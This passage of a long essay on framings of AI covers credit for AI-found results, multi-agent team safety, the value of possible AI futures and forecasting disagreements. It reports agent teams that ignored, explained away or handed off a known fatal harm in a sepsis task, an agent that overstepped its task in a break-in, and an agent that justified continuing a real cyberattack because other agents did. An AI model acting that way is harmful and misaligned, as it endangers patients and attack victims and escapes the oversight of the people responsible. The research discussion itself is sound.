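The agents solved the problem in the goal-directed sense, because the best way to predict their behavior would have been to assume they were looking for a proof, and they found one. But they did not choose the problem, and the staff's decision to concentrate on it probably mattered a good deal.

Other mathematicians also have a claim to credit. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on closely related equations. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started only after information about their unpublished work had reached it, and that hardly anyone else was trying the same route. Buckmaster says this is not an accusation, and does not claim to know how OpenAI's model found the proof or whether the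 pair's data played a part. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before the pair released it. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing flows that break down under an outside force. In November, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

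The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit and responsibility only to humans. The International Mathematical Union endorses the declaration, which makes human authors responsible for the correctness of a result and for citing the work it relies on. OpenAI's proof has a version in Lean, so a computer has checked that it is correct, but this check does not cover who deserves credit for the ideas, which is what the mathematicians are arguing about.

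The prize rules also assume that the solvers are people. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows a prize to go to one person or several, at least two years after publication. The institute considers whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and may include those people in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could share a prize for a proof they did not write. If the institute can't settle the attribution, it may award nothing. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

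Why the proof appeared in September 2026, and not years later, is a question about historical agency. The best answer probably combines earlier mathematics, much better models and a rumour about a competitor.

### Who found the enzyme system?

Also in September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that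 it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

Everyone agrees that the agents did the searching, but there is a dispute over who decided where they should look. The full record of their instructions could largely settle it. "Claude-led" is fair if staff asked only for anything unusual, but an exaggeration if they pointed the agents towards this kind of system. Even if the term is fair, the Copenhagen team could still have found the system first. In early October nobody yet knew what the system does, so much of the scientific work remained.

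### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that agents that behave well alone can behave badly as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. They gave the same job to either one agent or a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. They tested five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

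One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise is fatal if missed. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95% means catching at least 27 of them, which costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

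Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, which means they missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

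Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency if they think others could. Similarly, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. On average, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation works less well for the news task, where those behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

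| Remedy | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve each piece of work, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Did not close the gap |
| The manager tells every coder that they are personally responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| All nine agents share a group chat | Helped somewhat with two models |
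| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three of the five models |
| Safety lead and specification together | The most reliable remedy |

Making everyone responsible did not work, but giving one agent both the duty and the authority to fix problems often did. The specification did not lead agents to test more, so it seems to have helped by making them more cautious. The combination also worked fairly well on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. All five models were Anthropic's, so other developers' agents may respond differently.

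An agent that keeps to its own job may be behaving properly. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that exceeds its task can do harm, as happened at Hugging Face. Other agents can also encourage harmful conduct. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what other agents were doing.

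Even the safety lead is responsible only in the sense that it was given a job. Nobody can sue it if it fails, so the person who set up the team has to answer for the result. That person will have less of an excuse now that Srinivasan and colleagues have published a cheap remedy. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply the agents, because each could truthfully say that its own agent had behaved well in tests. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a legal writer who did not take part in the study, argues that proposed liability rules assume a single agent and that businesses have already moved beyond this.

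### Agent or tool?

A hospital could describe the sepsis team as nine agents that each stick to their own task, or as a tool that works badly unless someone sets it up to test the whole program. Both descriptions predict the same missed patients, so watching the team for longer would not show which is correct. The choice depends on what the description is for. Someone defending a server against an AI agent should think about the agent's goals, because they suggest what it will try next. An engineer who wants to prevent another attack needs to know how developers trained the agent and what access it had. A court deciding who should pay should probably treat the agent as a tool, since this directs attention to people and companies that have money.

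Speakers should not describe AI as an agent only when it suits them. A company may be tempted to call its models scientists when they make a discovery but products when they cause damage. It can use both descriptions, but credit and blame both require an agent that is responsible for its actions, so if an AI agent cannot be blamed for a break-in, it cannot be credited as the author of a proof either.

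## Value: what would make an AI future good

Nobody can blame a newborn baby or give her credit for anything, but it matters a great deal how her life goes. An AI that could feel might similarly matter for its own sake, even if no court could hold it responsible. Judging whether an AI future would be good therefore means deciding whose lives count, as well as what makes a life go well. People who argue about it mostly rely on six standards:

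- Welfare of people now alive: do the 8 billion people who already exist live longer and better?
- Welfare of all who could ever live: how much good do all lives contain, including lives that will begin only if people make certain choices?
- Fair distribution: who gets the benefits?
- Freedom from domination: can anyone interfere in other people's choices whenever they like?
- Meaningful activity: do people have things to do that are worth doing?
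- Value apart from humans: is anything good whether or not it benefits people, such as the happiness of an animal or an AI?

Four imagined futures help separate these standards. In the oligarchy, everyone is rich but a few owners of AI decide everything. In the guardian future, a benevolent AI governs well and people decide nothing. In the heirs' future, humans are gone and conscious AIs flourish. In the silent future, vast computation continues but nothing experiences any of it.

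| Standard | Oligarchy | Guardian | Heirs | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Good | Good | Terrible if AI killed them; otherwise it depends on how they lived | The same as for the heirs |
| All who could ever live | Good if the wealth lasts | Good | Possibly the best of the four | Nothing of value |
| Fair distribution | Poor: everyone has enough, but a few have far more | Good if the AI shares evenly | Depends on how the AIs share | Does not apply |
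| Freedom from domination | Fails | Fails | Depends on how the AIs treat one another | Nobody to dominate |
| Meaningful activity | Possible, but not in politics | Possible, but not in politics | Possible | None |
| Apart from humans | Depends on how the owners treat animals and AIs | Depends on what the AI cares about | Good | None, unless things can be good with nobody to experience them |

Avoiding unfairness and domination can't be all that matters, because an empty universe would contain neither. Maximizing total welfare can't easily be all that matters either, because that would justify killing everyone alive if happier beings took their place.

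### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for counting all possible lives comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. It has four premises:

1. A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of lives worth living.
2. Each of those lives would add to the value of the future, however many others there were and whenever they took place.
3. People can affect the chance that such a civilisation comes about.
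4. People should choose whatever has the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, should make reducing existential risk the top priority.

For the first premise, Bostrom assumes that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion biological humans, 10²³ people could live at once. Simulated people would need less room. Bostrom estimates that computers around one star could do 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10³⁸ minds at once across the supercluster. Even by the biological estimate, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

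Bostrom concludes that safety is worth a very long delay, even though delay wastes value, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of its value, the same as a rise of one percentage point in the chance that it never starts. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, the phrase in the title of Bostrom's paper refers to the loss from delay, but people now usually use it to mean the loss from never expanding into space.

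The second premise allows for goods other than happiness, such as friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as a large part of their value keeps adding up as the number of lives grows. Bostrom also allows for some discounting of the future, but the argument works only if the rate is very low. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and most of the supercluster would take millions of years to reach.

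Someone who accepts all four premises may still doubt that survival should come first. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could feasibly be. Removing the risk to survival would gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Ensuring that a surviving civilisation did as well as possible would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

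The ratio depends heavily on the 10%. If survivors could expect a future 80% as good as possible, the two gains would be equal. MacAskill also thinks that improving the long-run future is probably harder than preventing extinction, and concludes only that the two are of roughly similar priority. The calculation is still a good reason to care which future people survive into. An oligarchy, for instance, could prevent extinction but perpetuate its owners' mistakes for a billion years. MacAskill's goal is "viatopia", a society in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and major decisions are still open. Neither the oligarchy nor the guardian future fits this description well.

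### Do possible people have a claim?

A couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged the child. Critics of the second premise say the same about the 10²³ people who might have lived around other stars. According to the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because it is better or worse for particular people, and people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom says that on this view, if nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would be bad mainly because it would shorten existing lives by about 40 years on average. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty or disease. However, Bostrom thinks there is some chance that new medicine will let people alive today live that long. That chance would give them a stronger reason to avoid extinction than the lost 40 years would, but also a reason to develop technology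 quickly, before they die.

The strict version of this view has an awkward consequence. Almost any large decision changes who will be born, because it changes when couples meet and conceive. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons a town 300 years later. The people in that town would never have been born under a different policy, so if their lives are still worth living, the carelessness has not made anyone worse off, even though most people would say it was wrong.

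A more moderate version holds that people should care about whoever will exist, but have no reason to create happy people. Most people probably believe something close to this, but it is hard to make consistent. If creating a very happy person makes the world no better, and neither does creating a barely happy one, it is difficult to explain why creating the very happy person would be better. The objection therefore makes it reasonable to give possible lives less weight, but it doesn't show that they have none.

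How much weight they get makes an enormous practical difference. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist, a focus that Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds very uncharacteristic. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore raise average life expectancy if

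(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately. The launch is better than never building superintelligence as long as *x* is below about 97%. If medicine would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom concludes that when safety research can reduce a high initial risk, waiting is often better than launching at once, usually for less than ten years. He leaves possible future people for later work, so he isn't retracting his 2003 argument that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justified a delay of 10 million years. In this paper, a few years is often too long to wait because 170,000 people die every day.

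The 97% figure should also worry people who care only about the living. Three per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, so by the same calculation it would be justified to kill 97% of people for certain if that let the rest live 1,400 years. The calculation leaves out any objection to killing, and living people's hopes for their grandchildren and for the world after their own deaths.

### Tiny chances of vast value

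Bostrom writes that even "the slightest effect on the probability" of eventually settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. Critics object that this reasoning makes every decision depend on tiny probabilities. If 10²³ people could live at once for a billion years, there would be 10³⁰ lives of a century each. An act with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of securing them would be worth 10 billion lives in expectation. Under the fourth premise, that act would be better than saving a billion people for certain, although nobody can estimate a probability that small. A swindler could exploit such reasoning by promising even more lives in return for a donation.

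Ignoring small probabilities would cause other problems. Suppose a million people each have a separate one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If they all ignore that chance, nobody acts, even though together they had a good chance of preventing the catastrophe.

The objection has less force against the usual case for AI safety. Carlsmith puts the risk of catastrophe at more than 10%, and a 10% chance of losing 8 billion people would justify great efforts even if we didn't count future lives in other galaxies. The objection is strongest against someone who thinks the risk is tiny but still important because the future could be so large.

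### A kind master

The ancient Romans regarded a slave as unfree even if the master let the slave do anything, because the slave still needed the master's permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this republican idea of freedom over several decades, most recently in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). In Pettit's account, someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. They could interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving you about it or threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer who can fire workers for their political opinions might let them speak freely at election time. The workers then have some latitude but not liberty, because the employer could still decide to fire them for what they say.

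Some powers over people do not dominate them. A tax office interferes in everyone's choices, but citizens can challenge it in court and vote out the government behind it. Pettit asks only that people have enough security in the choices that matter most, such as where to live and whom to associate with, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test.

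The oligarchy clearly fails this test. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that technology companies already dominate people in this sense, because their algorithms can influence thoughts and elections while governments struggle to hold the companies accountable.

The guardian future is harder to judge, because the AI governs well. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would still be unfree, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Sparrow considers two ways to avoid this. The AI could ask people what they want before acting, but they would still depend on its goodwill if they couldn't overrule it. Or its designers could make it incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that this is possible with a superintelligence, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

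In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that even a good God does not exist, since nobody could overrule God either. Luck imagines humanity becoming rich and corrupt with an AI's help and deciding to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to building one. An AI that could stop this would be better than one that had to obey. Luck therefore thinks we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons. Parents, for example, have power that their children cannot check.

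Luck's example shows that it can be good for someone to have the power to stop an atrocity, but the guardian decides everything. A court can stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette without choosing the child's school. Most children also outgrow their parents' authority, whereas people in the guardian future never outgrow the guardian's. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. So Luck's argument supports an AI with a few emergency powers much better than it supports the guardian.

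If people are certain that the guardian will never mistreat them, the main remaining objection is to their status. Not everyone finds that objection equally serious. Pettit's paper replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can subordinate or be subordinated. The guardian would therefore subordinate no one, and all humans could be equals under it, whereas the oligarchs would rank above everybody else. Someone who agrees with Kolodny could much prefer the guardian to the oligarchy, although Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable. Both futures fail Pettit's standard. A guardian that people could dismiss would meet it more easily, but people would then be deciding whether to keep it.

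### When nothing needs doing

People who could dismiss the guardian might still have nothing useful to do. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which AI does all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which it can also do almost everything else better than people. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept, and an AI could put a new language into your brain without your having to study it.

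Shallow redundancy seems manageable. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* points to aristocrats, monks, athletes and retired people, who fill their days without needing a job. But deep redundancy would also remove the practical reason for going to the gym or learning Spanish.

In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom builds up a good life for such a world by starting with pleasure, then adding things worth taking pleasure in, such as beauty and understanding. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club and would gain nothing by carrying it there.

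Bostrom argues that other people can give us real purposes. This is his best reply to anyone who still feels that games are not enough because nothing depends on them. If a friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding, an AI can write a better one, but that wouldn't meet her request because she wants you to write it. Similarly, a religious community can't keep up its rituals by having robots perform them. These purposes survive deep redundancy because they don't require people to be better than AI at anything.

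These purposes require people to keep wanting things from one another. Bostrom accepts that AI companions could become better company than most humans. If your friend would rather have the AI's speech, that purpose disappears. The reply also offers little to someone whose main satisfaction comes from curing diseases or making discoveries that the world needs.

Hammerton raises a related problem from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in deep utopia could not do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible, but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against other theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Ordinary life gives Bostrom's suggestion some support. Amateur pianists find playing worthwhile even though they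 can hear better performances at any time, and people rarely think that grandparents' lives become empty once nobody depends on them.

Even if Wolfram is right that automation will never finish all the work, a better AI might do what remains before people do.

### How the framings would judge

Few supporters of the six framings have discussed these exact futures, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from what they have written about other questions.

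| Framing | Oligarchy | Guardian | Heirs | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bad, and a catastrophe if it permanently wastes most of the future | Split: a rescue, or permanent disempowerment in comfort | Split: extinction, or a future that keeps its potential | The worst of the four |
| Normal technology | Bad, but institutions can prevent it | Bad: people should stay in control | Bad, but too remote to plan for | Bad, but too remote to plan for |
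| Social power | The failure it warns about | Bad: nobody can refuse, and somebody chose the AI's values | Bad unless people freely agreed to it | Bad |
| Economic abundance | Split: is it enough that everyone is rich? | Split: wealth without self-determination | Failure: the wealth was meant for people | Failure: output that nobody enjoys |
| Autonomous computation | Depends on what people want | Doubtful: no AI can govern without surprises | A new history with goals that people might not recognise | Much like nature with nobody in it |
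| Posthuman transition | Disappointing if the owners prevent further change | Split: a successful handover, or humanity kept as it is | Split: success, or the end of people who hoped to transform themselves | Split: does a successor have to be conscious? |

Disagreements about the oligarchy are mostly about whether wealth is enough. Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, and by that measure the oligarchy succeeds. Amodei wants society to keep its self-determination, so he would have to call both the oligarchy and the guardian future failures. Critics of corporate power would agree, though they might add that his own company is a step towards the oligarchy.

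People who fear existential risk disagree most sharply about who should inherit the future. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which a flourishing AI civilisation that replaced humanity might fulfil. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reserve the term for human extinction, so they would call the same future an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares take a position in between. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they don't much mind whether our descendants or creations have two eyes or five, but they want the future to contain beings who care about one another and live full lives. They would consider a galaxy packed with tiny minds that feel nothing but maximum pleasure a tragedy, even though its total welfare might be very high.

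Yudkowsky and Soares also think a future of machines that feel nothing is more likely than one with conscious heirs. They guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is well under 50%, because it could probably plan and build efficiently without any. A visitor might not be able to tell the two futures apart, since machines that felt nothing could still build cities and talk about their feelings.

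Supporters of a posthuman transition would disagree about the silent future if they learned that nothing in it was conscious. That future would fail Faggella's test, because he requires a worthy successor to be conscious. Sutton's main reason for pride is that designed beings are the next great stage of the universe, which would seem to apply whether or not they felt anything.

Wolfram's view gives even less guidance. He treats human intelligence as one expression of a vast computational universe in The Trajectory's *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist?*, an interview with Faggella. He has also argued that a digital mind could have a meaningful inner life, partly because nothing could work out its future faster than the mind could live it. But this property, called computational irreducibility, can't be what makes a computation valuable. Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton,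 seems to be irreducible too, and there is no reason to think anything is lost when someone stops running it.

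## Whether one framing should come first

People who agree about which futures would be good can still disagree about which framing of AI should come first, partly because the meaning of "mainly" in a claim like "AI is mainly a normal technology" depends on the purpose of the description. Several such descriptions can be true at once. Vesuvius, for example, is mainly a national park near Naples on an ordinary day, and will very probably still be one next year. For someone assessing the region's risks, it is mainly a volcano with hundreds of thousands of people living around it. For a town's planning office, it may be mainly a reason to keep the roads out of town clear.

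Someone who calls AI "mainly" one thing may mean that this description is the most accurate now, or the most likely to be accurate later. They may also mean that it is the most important possibility in expectation (its probability multiplied by its stakes), or the most useful starting point for policy.

### Four meanings, different winners

The normal technology framing describes the present best. AI has helped programmers write far more code but publish only about 30% more releases, most firms use it lightly, and people still largely decide what it works on. The social power framing fits almost as well, and the two are compatible, since a technology can spread slowly and still belong to a few companies. Neither framing covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which doesn't look like slow diffusion or like an owner getting what it wanted.

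Which framing is most likely to describe the future depends on how far ahead we look. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the normal technology framing only for the foreseeable future, so it is a reasonable guess for 2028 and a much weaker one for 2080. No other framing obviously replaces it, because very capable AI could make everyone rich, make a few people all-powerful, or do both.

Existential risk usually comes first if the framings are ranked by expected importance, but not at every probability of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths. Economic abundance can be of similar importance at that probability. About 62 million people die each year, so medicine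 that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save about 6 million lives for every year sooner it arrived. A more worried group in the same project put the chance at 20%, or 1.6 billion expected deaths, which places existential risk well ahead even if future generations count for nothing. Someone who gives full weight to digital minds that may one day exist could put the posthuman transition first.

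A framing is useful for policy if officials can act on it with the information and support they can get. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talking about extinction has been a poor way to win support, because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. But this advice is about what moves the public, and a law passed because of worries about jobs may do nothing about a system that resists shutdown.

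### Facts or values?

Evidence can settle some disagreements about facts, but not a pure conflict of values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much of the debate is about facts and how much is about values. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then broke the summaries into chains of reasoning and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or an evaluation. They also filled in premises the speakers had left unstated. This gave 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196.

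On each of three topics, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic conclusion from a different speaker. Where two conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that do not merely follow from other disagreements. If people disagreed equally about all types of premise, each type's share of root disagreements would match its share of all premises.

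| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks personal AI assistants will block attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and thinks nobody would get a second chance after a failure.

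Values seemed to matter more on the third topic, AI's effect on human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, reported that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but thought that contact with real people was better. The greater role of values on this topic could be due to chance, because it had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

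This is good evidence that the public argument over extinction and jobs is mostly about what will happen and why. It is weaker evidence about all six framings, because when both sides want humanity to survive, they will argue little about whether it should. If Sutton and Kulveit debated whether AI should succeed humanity, they would be arguing about values almost from the start.

Manifestos show more conflict over values than interviews do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text for each of three narratives: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for existential risk; Andreessen's manifesto, for accelerating AI; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, for critical scholarship.

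| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Humanity survives only if it keeps dangerous AI from being built | Growth and plenty without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety first; laboratories are not taking the danger seriously | Ambition and free markets; regulators hold back builders | Care and shared authority; communities can refuse |
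| Role of science and technology | May pass out of human hands | The source of material and moral progress | Always political, and sometimes best left unbuilt |
| What people can still do | Agree internationally on an off switch | Let markets and entrepreneurs work | Organise from below and redistribute power |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That seems unfair. A doctor who says an infection will kill you unless you take an antibiotic isn't a fatalist. They could fairly make the milder criticism that each text offers one kind of remedy and gives little attention to the others.

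They would rather have governments adjust policies based on observable results than assign systems to risk categories in advance, as the European Union's AI Act does. A "low-risk" system may do harm when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. Like resilience, adjusting policies this way suits only harms that a society can survive, so choosing it partly means assuming the answer to the question that divides MIRI from its critics.

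People also choose framings for reasons that have little to do with facts or values. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used software to find the main topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that framings help people keep up with the news, talk to people from other groups, decide who is responsible for AI's effects, and weigh priorities against one another. An engineer might call AI "just a tool" to reassure a relative and "an agent" when planning a project, without changing their mind about any fact.

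Anthis and colleagues describe three debates about how to frame AI: whether people design it or its abilities emerge from enormous amounts of computing, whether it is a tool or a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. People can combine positions in these debates freely. Someone may think AI is only a tool and still want to slow down because they distrust the people who control it.

### What forecasting records can settle

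If much of the disagreement is about the future, one step is to see who predicts well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events over short periods. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

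Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was whether AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

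The data don't show that the experts' 3% is nearer the truth. The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons. People's accuracy had no clear relationship to their views of long-run risk.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so ten months later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take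 six to 18 months.

The most dramatic forecasts have also missed. By May 2026, the *AI 2027* team estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in their scenario, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts. AI had sped up its own development only 17% as much as they had predicted, though METR has since found a substantial speed-up at Anthropic.

All of this concerns what AI can do. A forecaster who was wrong about how AI would do in a mathematics contest has probably misjudged the pace of progress, but may still be right about whether a capable system would seize power.

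Eleven of the institute's sceptics and eleven of its worriers spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 trying to settle that question by argument. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public attention to AI risk, not to anything a sceptic had told them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

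The two groups agreed on more than these figures show. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their figures for existential catastrophe cover only extinction and a near-total, practically permanent collapse, so they exclude a world in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control.

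The Forecasting Research Institute traces the remaining gap partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, and neither group could show that its own was the right one to apply to AI. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, sees this as part of a wider problem in which society has no shared standard for what justifies a claim about the future.

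### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Putting one framing first could draw attention away from other problems that need it, even if that framing deserved priority. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that criticized talk of an AI doomsday for this reason.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

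As expected, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second of these increases was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. If people had a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two kinds of risk, concern about present harms should have fallen.

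One result did look like crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

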